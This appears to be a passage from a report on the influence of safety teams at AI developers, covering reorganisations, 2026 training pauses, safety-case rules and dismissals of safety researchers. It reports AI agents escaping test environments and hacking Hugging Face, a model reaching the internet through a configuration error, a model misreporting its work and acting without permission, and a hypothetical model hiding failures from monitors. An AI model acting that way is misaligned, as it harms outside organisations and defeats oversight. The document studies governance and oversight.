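Critics of the merger argued, in The Next Web's summary, that a safety team has less independence and less power to delay a product when it reports to a research leader. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* describes a separate team as a counterweight to the people working to make models more capable. Chen's own reason for the change partly supports the critics. Faster releases make it more useful to involve the safety team early, but they also give a research leader more to lose from a slow review.

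If research and safety had separate heads who disagreed about Kestrel, they would have to take the dispute to the chief executive, who would hear both sides. A vice-president in charge of both can settle it herself. She might well choose safety every time, but the chief executive and the board would not learn of the dispute unless she told them.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before internal use as well as before release, so how early safety staff get involved depends less on whom they report to. A safety team with its own managers could carry out both reviews without being the last to hear about a model, but it would still miss the earlier meeting where the researchers chose the data.

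Achiam left around the time of the July changes, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Tom's Guide rightly warns against assuming a common motive, and OpenAI's heads of revenue and operations also left that year. The motives may matter less to the remaining staff than the loss of managers who knew how to get a decision changed.

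David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company soon afterwards. In an October 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care and that new rules alone would not fix this, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He would probably consider this focus on organisation charts misplaced. But he also wanted developers to adopt the redundant safeguards of nuclear power stations and airports, which rely heavily on separate people checking each other's work.

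### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and had given its work on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior people in existing teams.

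An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," in a statement that Constantin (2026) added to *OpenAI preparedness team*. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes the same statement. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report by 18 August. Constantin admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing her article.

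The two sides disagree mainly about what to call the arrangement. Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI to focus on AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. If that is correct, he now works on one kind of catastrophic risk, whereas his whole job used to be comparing all of them. Constantin concluded in her original article that no single team had an overview of all the risks any more. This is slightly overstated, because Jain supervises all three leaders and the Safety Advisory Group still receives their reports. But Jain also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work, so she has less time to compare risks than a full-time head of Preparedness would.

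The difference matters for dangers that fall into more than one category. An agent that broke into other companies' servers and used them to improve itself would concern both the cybersecurity leader and the self-improvement leader, and each could reasonably expect the other to test for it. OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing who assigns such cases and who pays for the tests. The timing made the question more pressing, because OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August. There is no public evidence that the reorganisation improved or worsened the assessment of Astra.

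### Other developers

In November 2023, *The Information* reported that Meta had made a similar change earlier, splitting up its Responsible AI team, which dated from 2019, and moving most of the staff to the group building generative AI products. Even before that, the team apparently had little autonomy, since it had to negotiate at length with other groups before carrying out its plans. Meta said it would continue to invest in responsible development.

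Meta also shows how a company can bypass reviewers without moving them. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its assessments of privacy and other risks in its apps. Human reviewers had previously had to approve changes. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta said people would still examine new and complicated cases. These reviews covered features of apps like Instagram, not the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, but a questionnaire has the same weakness in both settings because the people who want the launch supply the answers.

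Elon Musk's xAI is an extreme example of integration. CNN reported in January 2026 that xAI's safety team, already small compared with those of its rivals, had recently lost several members. A month later, a former employee told *The Verge* that safety was "a dead org" at the company. Musk's view was that safety is everyone's job and that a separate department would exist mainly to reassure outsiders. He has a point, because Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling predicts departments of that kind. But an engineer at xAI who thinks a model is dangerous still needs to know who is responsible for hearing the concern, and the passage on risk owners in xAI's 2025 framework is too vague to help much.

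Google offers the best case for integration. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models, which is essentially Chen's argument. That August, Google DeepMind's AGI safety researchers wrote that their team had grown by 39 per cent in the previous year and by 37 per cent so far in 2024. The team was part of a larger organisation that also did safety training for the current Gemini models. These figures are the team's own and measure staff rather than influence, but they show that a company can bring safety researchers closer to its products without shrinking its long-term safety work.

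Fortune (2024) reported that Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Leike was to report to Jared Kaplan, according to TechCrunch. Kaplan later became the Responsible Scaling Officer, which gave him authority over releases as well as alignment research. Yet Anthropic placed its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, in its policy division. Anthropic therefore has safety teams both inside and outside its research organisation, so its experience can't easily be cited in favour of either design.

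Across the five companies, reorganisation mostly moves safety staff closer to the people building models, with varying effects on their influence. Google DeepMind's teams kept growing and their leaders stayed, while OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its leaders and compute and was then disbanded, all within a year.

### What ethics staff told interviewers

For their 2019 article *Owning Ethics*, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed technology company employees whose jobs resemble those of safety staff at frontier AI developers. These employees, whom they called "ethics owners", had to turn public concern about technology into procedures that engineers would follow. The article describes three beliefs that shaped what they could do: that technology can solve most problems, that talented engineers are the best people to solve them, and that the market limits what a company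 can afford. Ethics owners who reject these beliefs have trouble getting colleagues to listen, while those who accept them are heard but tend to produce checklists and training courses that do not change the product. Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable study of safety teams at frontier developers.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about two dozen people who had worked on AI ethics in technology companies. They found that policies, practices and results were poorly connected, and they identified three main obstacles to ethics work. Product launches took priority. Companies rewarded measurable results, and ethics staff had few to show. Reorganisations also kept breaking up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to get things done.

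The last finding helps explain why a reorganisation that keeps every job can still weaken a team. An adviser without a veto depends on colleagues who trust her enough to tell her things early. If Kestrel's head of safety has spent a year building that trust with the coding group, and the company then dissolves the group, she has to start again with people who don't know her. Ali and colleagues also found that staff took a considerable personal risk by raising problems, since no procedure protected them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, described a similar fear among their former colleagues in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

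Both studies are good at showing how influence works, but they cannot show how common these problems are. People who are frustrated with their employers may be more willing to talk to researchers, and neither research team could check most of what it heard against company records. Ethics staff in 2019 were also in a weaker position than evaluators are now, because they often had no result that engineers would accept as proof that a product was unfair. An evaluator can show executives a model breaking into a test network. The pressure of launches and the damage from reorganisation probably apply to frontier developers too, but the complaint about having nothing to measure applies less.

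### Risk managers at American banks

Banks have had risk managers for decades and went through a crisis that tested them, so there is data on how risk management works there. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 large, publicly listed American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. The index also included how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

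Pay relative to the chief executive's is a better sign of influence than job title, because a bank can give anyone a senior title but is less likely to pay someone nearly as much as the chief executive and then ignore them.

Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating profits and better shareholder returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a high score in one year tended to be followed by lower tail risk in the next.

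This could still be mostly correlation rather than causation. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case weakening the officer would change little. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of differences that never change, such as a long tradition of caution. It doesn't remove the effect of a change in the board's caution that alters both the officer's power and the bank's lending in the same year.

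The measure would transfer to AI companies fairly easily. One could record whether the head of safety is an executive, whom she reports to, and how her pay compares with that of the head of research. OpenAI's score would presumably have fallen in July 2026, when it placed a vice-president between the head of safety systems and the chief research officer, if the first had previously reported directly to the second. The result transfers less well, because a bank that takes too much risk loses its own money, which gives its shareholders some reason to want a strong risk officer, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, and no set of catastrophes on which to compare them.

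### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers suspected damage and requested images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but mission managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had hit shuttles before without disaster, and the managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

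In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The shuttle programme was responsible for cost and schedule, and it also paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. Safety staff attended the important meetings about the foam but contributed little, and the engineers who were most worried did not find the safety organisation useful.

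The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would set technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. A programme manager who thought foam strikes were harmless would have to convince an engineer who had no stake in launching on time.

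In the terms of the earlier table, this design completely separates pay and priorities while trying to avoid late knowledge. Because programmes need waivers throughout a project, the authority hears about problems well before launch. For Kestrel, the head of safety might set a rule in January that the filter must stop 98 per cent of attacks. In May, the product group would need a waiver from her to accept 80 per cent. Her funding would have to come from the board, because headquarters in a company usually means the chief executive who wants the launch.

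NASA adopted the plan with changes. It set up the authority and within a few years gave much of it to senior engineers at its research and flight centres, but kept their funding separate from that of the programmes they checked. This is close to the mixed design, in which safety staff work near the project but are paid from outside it.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. NASA's engineers had written requirements for how a shuttle should perform, including one that debris should not hit it, so everyone could recognise the foam strikes as violations even if managers accepted them. AI developers have few requirements that precise, and an authority over waivers has little to do if the standard is that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" a risk. NASA also had no competitor about to launch its own shuttle. An AI company that gives its head of safety this much power takes a commercial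 risk that NASA never faced, and would be more likely to take that risk if its rivals had to do the same.

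## When safety concerns have stopped training or a release

The best-known dispute before 2026 about testing a frontier model concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on the planned date, 13 May 2024. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet that date. One employee told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch.

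OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. According to the *Post*, an unnamed member of its Preparedness team said the testers had finished their work but the company was rethinking how it ran such tests. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 after training it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"*. A week may be enough to test a model that can do little more than its predecessor, but testers first have to establish how much more it can do.

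That September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had sped up the launch of GPT-4o to get it out before Google's developer conference, which opened the day after the launch. Its sources also said that a later analysis had found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. That account still conflicts with the safety report OpenAI published in August, which graded persuasion "medium", a level its rules at the time allowed.

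According to these accounts, the safety staff reported what they could find out in a week and the model passed, so nobody had to overrule them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the launch date had lowered the staff's chance of knowing the facts, and therefore their influence.

OpenAI faced the complaint again in April 2025, when the press reported that it had cut its safety testing much further since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

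Three months later, Sam Altman himself indefinitely postponed the release of an open model's weights so that OpenAI could run more safety tests. The release was about a week away and already a month late. He pointed out that nobody can recall weights after publication, according to *Techcrunch*, a Greek article on Liberal.gr based on TechCrunch's coverage. OpenAI published the model on 5 August, after its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had agreed that even a version testers had deliberately trained for misuse did not reach High capability.

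The delay lasted about three weeks, and no scandal preceded it. Altman had a competitive reason to hurry, because a Chinese rival, Moonshot AI, released its own open model on the day he announced the postponement. But safety may not have been the only reason for waiting, since the vice-president in charge of the model also said his team wanted a model it could be proud of "along every axis".

### The stops of 2026

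OpenAI and Anthropic announced more stops in the second half of 2026 than in all the years before. The table covers the main ones.

| What stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff's access to a model for long tasks (announced in July) | Failures during limited internal use | Not stated; limited access later returned |
| OpenAI's research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet (July) | The Hugging Face incident | Limited use returned fairly quickly; much Astra work was still on hold on 18 August |
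| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release (by August) | The Hugging Face incident and early tests of Astra | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run (by August) | The same two events | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments (by August) | Its own models' unauthorised access to other organisations during tests | Several weeks |
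| OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models (September) | A research model that reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in internal alignment tests | OpenAI dropped this version |
| Anthropic's pre-training of its next frontier model (November) | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January |

In most of these cases, the company announced the decision without naming who made it. Chief executives or heads of research and safety later explained the reasons, but that doesn't show who first asked for the stop.

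The earliest case in the table is one of the more encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let a few employees use a model trained to work on its own for long periods, then suspended access after they saw failures that its pre-release tests had missed. Staff built new tests from those failures, improved the monitoring and restored limited access. OpenAI lost little by suspending access, because the model had no customers, but the company also faced little pressure to do so.

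### OpenAI in August

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do. The incident led the company to write stricter rules for training and testing as well as release.

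OpenAI first cut off frontier models in its research clusters from code execution and internet tools. Staff then reviewed the work job by job to decide what could safely resume. Early results on Astra gave the company another reason for caution. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

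Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* explained that the company had not stopped all research, training or products, so the pause was narrower than many headlines implied. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first, so safety researchers could resume before many of their colleagues.

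OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to frontier research but was vague about how large the cost was. The 20 per cent overhead for monitoring is a share of the compute used to run the monitored models, so it is less than a fifth of OpenAI's total compute.

OpenAI resumed the largest run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra on 3 September. On 18 August it had said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, but it had not published how much evidence would be enough. Outsiders therefore had no standard for judging whether it resumed because the evidence had become good enough or because the schedule had become too tight.

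It is also unclear who decided. According to Business Today, Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, said of the new requirements that people cannot proceed for "as long as it takes to get there". Because Glaese ran research as well as safety, we can't tell whether safety staff stopped the researchers or a research leader accepted a delay to her own programme.

Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety, and he told a journalist that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the effort legitimate but said more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, being hard to replace gave safety staff some influence that no framework mentions.

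### Eleven days in September

OpenAI stopped more work the following month, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models. The pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which a research model exploited a configuration error during training, gained limited internet access and queried a public chatbot.

To decide when to restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. Staff fixed the flaws and improved the monitoring and shutdown systems. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

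This ending was better than August's because it followed a test that the company could fail, and at first did. However, OpenAI designed the test and judged the result. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, so the public had no chance to question it beforehand.

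No outsider seems to have forced the September pause. OpenAI noticed and contained the problem itself, under monitoring rules it had tightened after July. But the company was already under heavy scrutiny, and it would have been very embarrassing if it had kept training and another model had broken into somebody's servers.

In late November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for common safety standards by citing the competitive disadvantage the pause had created, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports their complaint that the company had to make such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. The complaint is fair, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to emphasise how large the disadvantage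 was.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI pulled it on 28 September because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the interview at length.

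This case gives better evidence than the others that safety staff can stop a product. Researchers found the problem, the head of safety explained it publicly, and no customer or hacked company had complained about the model. OpenAI also said the case was separate from its decision the week before to pause training of other models.

The decision may still have been fairly easy. Altman described it on CNBC as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a safety problem, so product managers may have agreed with the researchers. The company also planned to reuse the base model for further training, which preserved the most expensive part of the work.

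Kestrel writes excellent code, customers want it, and the people it might harm are the owners of other companies' servers. If OpenAI had abandoned a model like that on the advice of its safety staff, shortly before a rival's launch, the decision would be much harder to explain as ordinary quality control.

### Anthropic and Meta

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. By the end of the month, it had disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause.

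Both statements can be true, since Anthropic could pause certain training environments while continuing other work on the same models. But an outsider who read only the first would have thought the situation was calmer than it was. This stop also came after an incident. Anthropic's models, too, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations during tests, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet.

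On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay, moving the pre-training of the company's next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company wanted time to protect its model weights better and strengthen alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety work.

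A delay before pre-training is notable because safety teams normally have little influence at that stage. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Moving 100 people is harder to reverse than a promise of computing power, although most of them came from ordinary technical work and may return to it.

It is less clear that anyone inside Anthropic could have insisted on the delay. By late September, thezvi thought that the company's newest model, Opus 5.5, had given it a clear lead at the high end. Since February, Anthropic has made pausing depend on having such a lead, and executives judge whether it does, so the delay may have been entirely their choice. Amodei also announced the delay alongside proposals for legislation on the pace of AI development, and a company that has just slowed down can argue for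 such legislation more convincingly.

The evidence about Meta is thinner. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to coordinate a slowdown. His remark supports the idea that companies sometimes wait voluntarily, but he is the executive with the most to gain from that conclusion, and we learn little from it about what Meta's safety staff had asked for.

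### Safety cases before training continues

On the day it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for the safety cases it wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Staff would have to explain how they train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. They would also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and further work would be blocked at set levels. If the monitoring system detected serious misbehaviour, it would alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. The guidelines also cover how to investigate incidents.

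The approval procedure could change the head of safety's position more than any of these technical measures. As thezvi summarises it, staff first record their dissents in "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and work out why. Senior leaders then approve the run. OpenAI lists these as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If all three have to agree, the head of safety can veto further training of a model, a power that SAG does not have over releases.

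Suppose that in March, halfway through its training, Kestrel starts hiding failed attempts from its monitors. Under the older procedure, the head of safety could only warn her colleagues. The guidelines would let her refuse to sign until the researchers fixed the problem or persuaded her that it was harmless.

Her veto would be weaker than it looks. The other two signatories both lead research, and her manager reports to the chief research officer, if the newsletter aidatumpoint is right about the reporting lines. The company could also replace her if she refused too often. thezvi wants the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too, so that a decision does not depend on one level of management.

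OpenAI has good reason to treat full safety cases as an aspiration for now, because each new generation of models can behave in ways nobody has seen. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can draw on decades of crashes and known failure rates. But OpenAI can't enforce safety cases against itself while they are only an aspiration.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. For what the guidelines don't cover, OpenAI described three stages in November: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

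The reviews cover different questions because the model has different access at each stage. During research, staff cannot yet trust the model's alignment, so they rely mainly on isolation and monitoring. Employees who use it for practical work have to give it more access, so its own behaviour matters more. Kestrel's first review would examine how the model behaves when it can read the company's code and email, and the second what customers and attackers could do with it.

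OpenAI requires these reviews but says only that SAG "may" take part. It had already required an alignment evaluation of Astra before wider internal use. OpenAI has been firmer about requiring tests than about requiring anyone outside the model's own team to read the results.

Altman and Brockman proposed in November that every leading developer show that its safeguards are sufficient before its models cross agreed capability thresholds. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI published, according to InfoCom. The proposal also left open who would enforce the thresholds. Until the questions of measurement and enforcement are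 settled, each company would in practice decide for itself when it has to show that its safeguards are sufficient.

### Authority or pressure?

On an optimistic reading, safety staff gained authority in 2026. Their tests led OpenAI to drop a release, and they now share the power to interrupt a training run when an alarm goes off. Anthropic moved far more of its engineers into safety work than would have seemed likely a few years earlier.

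A more sceptical reading is that executives acted because of public and legal pressure, while safety staff supplied the reasons. Most of the stops followed an incident. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be critical, American lawmakers were already calling for new measures, including an AI Kill Switch Act, according to material from Rep. Lieu's office. Prominent safety experts had signed a public letter calling for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a second disaster would have been very expensive. Axios reported that OpenAI told reporters its new measures were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face, but a company in its position would probably say so whether or not it was true.

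The timing of the lawsuits weakens them as evidence of pressure on OpenAI. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development at about the time OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, too late to have caused the decision. California sued in November, after the August and September pauses had ended. It accused OpenAI of a culture "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Fear of such lawsuits could still have influenced OpenAI's lawyers from July onwards.

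Executives may also have recognised the danger themselves. Pachocki admitted that his company had underestimated its model, and a break-in at another company demonstrates the danger very clearly. In Aghion and Tirole's model, leaders who can see a danger for themselves no longer need to rely on their advisers. The company might then become more cautious even as its safety team's real authority fell. Counting stops cannot distinguish this from a real gain in the team's power.

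Dates would help show how much authority the safety staff had. If they asked for better monitoring in the spring and executives agreed only after the July incident, then the incident rather than the staff persuaded them. If the researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra got their way within days, despite objections from the people selling it, that would suggest they had authority. It would also help to know whether the head of safety had to approve the restarts on 28 August and 1 October, and whether she had asked for more time. OpenAI could publish most of this without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

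Rules that OpenAI wrote because of a scandal could still give safety staff lasting power, as accident investigations have shaped aviation. The strongest evidence of whether they do will come after public attention has moved on. If the company relaxes the rules as soon as a competitor pulls ahead, the sceptics will have been right to doubt them.

### The objections nobody hears about

These cases are a biased sample, because companies mostly announce the stops they agreed to. When executives reject an objection, the public usually learns of it only through a leak, as with GPT-4o, or not at all. The public also doesn't hear about concerns that researchers keep to themselves because an earlier warning annoyed their manager. Outsiders therefore can't work out how often companies act on safety staff's objections, because they don't know how many objections staff raise.

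A list of pauses also omits some successes. For example, a researcher might persuade a colleague to leave dangerous material out of the training data, preventing a problem before it could lead to a pause.

Staff can also fail to see a reason to object. In June 2026, the OpenAI employees who looked into the suspicious activity before the Hugging Face attack advised that the evaluation could continue, so giving them a veto would not have stopped it.

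Delays requested for safety reasons can stay hidden from the public. The two that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested and obtained became known only because the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit about something else.

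## Dissent, dismissal and whistleblower protection

*The New York Times* reported that, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats repeated this account in a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The same day, OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. If the account is accurate, the company was persuaded only after the attack. The two employees seem to have identified the right problem, though the monitoring they wanted might not have worked as well as the new monitors.

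### Where an overruled employee can go

Suppose one of Kestrel's evaluators reports on 20 May that the filter misses one attack in five, and the chief executive decides to launch on 1 June anyway. The evaluator can go back to her manager with better evidence. This breaks no confidentiality rule, and a manager who respects her may reopen the question. But she depends on his goodwill, and he decides her bonus and next assignment.

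An internal reporting policy can let the evaluator take the complaint past him. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected breach of the framework under the company's policy on raising concerns. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised anonymous reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a path to the board if the complaint concerned the officer himself. Anonymity won't help the evaluator much if only three people ran Kestrel's tests. The policies also deal mainly with breaches, and a chief executive who accepts a "residual risk" under OpenAI's rules may not have committed one.

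A board committee could halt the launch, and its members don't report to the chief executive, but he may still find out who went to them. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board. An employee also can't know whether the committee's advice affects the company's decisions. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI in September whether it had rejected any recommendations from its Safety and Security Committee.

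A regulator can demand answers from the company, and some laws forbid the company to punish the evaluator for contacting a regulator. But she would have to show that the law covers her concern, and an official new to the case may not act in the twelve days before the launch. A newspaper could publish sooner. Journalists can withhold her name, but the company can look for the source and dismiss her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

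Finally, she can resign. Jan Leike's public resignation in 2024 drew attention to OpenAI's safety work, and an Anthropic researcher who resigned in 2026 with dire warnings about AI caught lawmakers' attention, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). However, if she resigns over Kestrel, she loses access to the test results, and the company will no longer have her there to object to the next model.

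### Non-disparagement agreements and the right to warn

Until May 2024, employees who resigned from OpenAI could also lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

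In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little use because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, tolerate open criticism, and protect staff who go public after other channels have failed. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes them as saying they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the financial incentive to avoid oversight.

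Whistleblowers then complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff waive their federal right to whistleblower rewards and penalised them for raising concerns with regulators, according to The Hill's *Senators press OpenAI over safety concerns after whistleblower complaint*. In a U.S. Senate letter, lawmakers noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and rules against retaliation, and asked whether it did the same.

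OpenAI told US lawmakers on 31 July 2024 that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except mutual ones (NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*). This made it safer to criticise the company but did not release anyone from confidentiality. Under such terms, Kestrel's evaluator could publicly call her employer careless, but could not disclose that the filter missed one attack in five.

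The company could still dismiss staff, and a dismissal is harder to interpret than a contract. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that coworkers who see this may keep quiet.

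### The dismissals of October 2026

The same difficulty arose when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Korbak had helped find out why monitorability had fallen in models of Astra's class. He was also the technical contact for METR, the independent organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni took part in the investigation too. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme.

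All three had publicly expressed alarm. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. In a post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI also told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood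 Research, which had worked with METR on the investigation.

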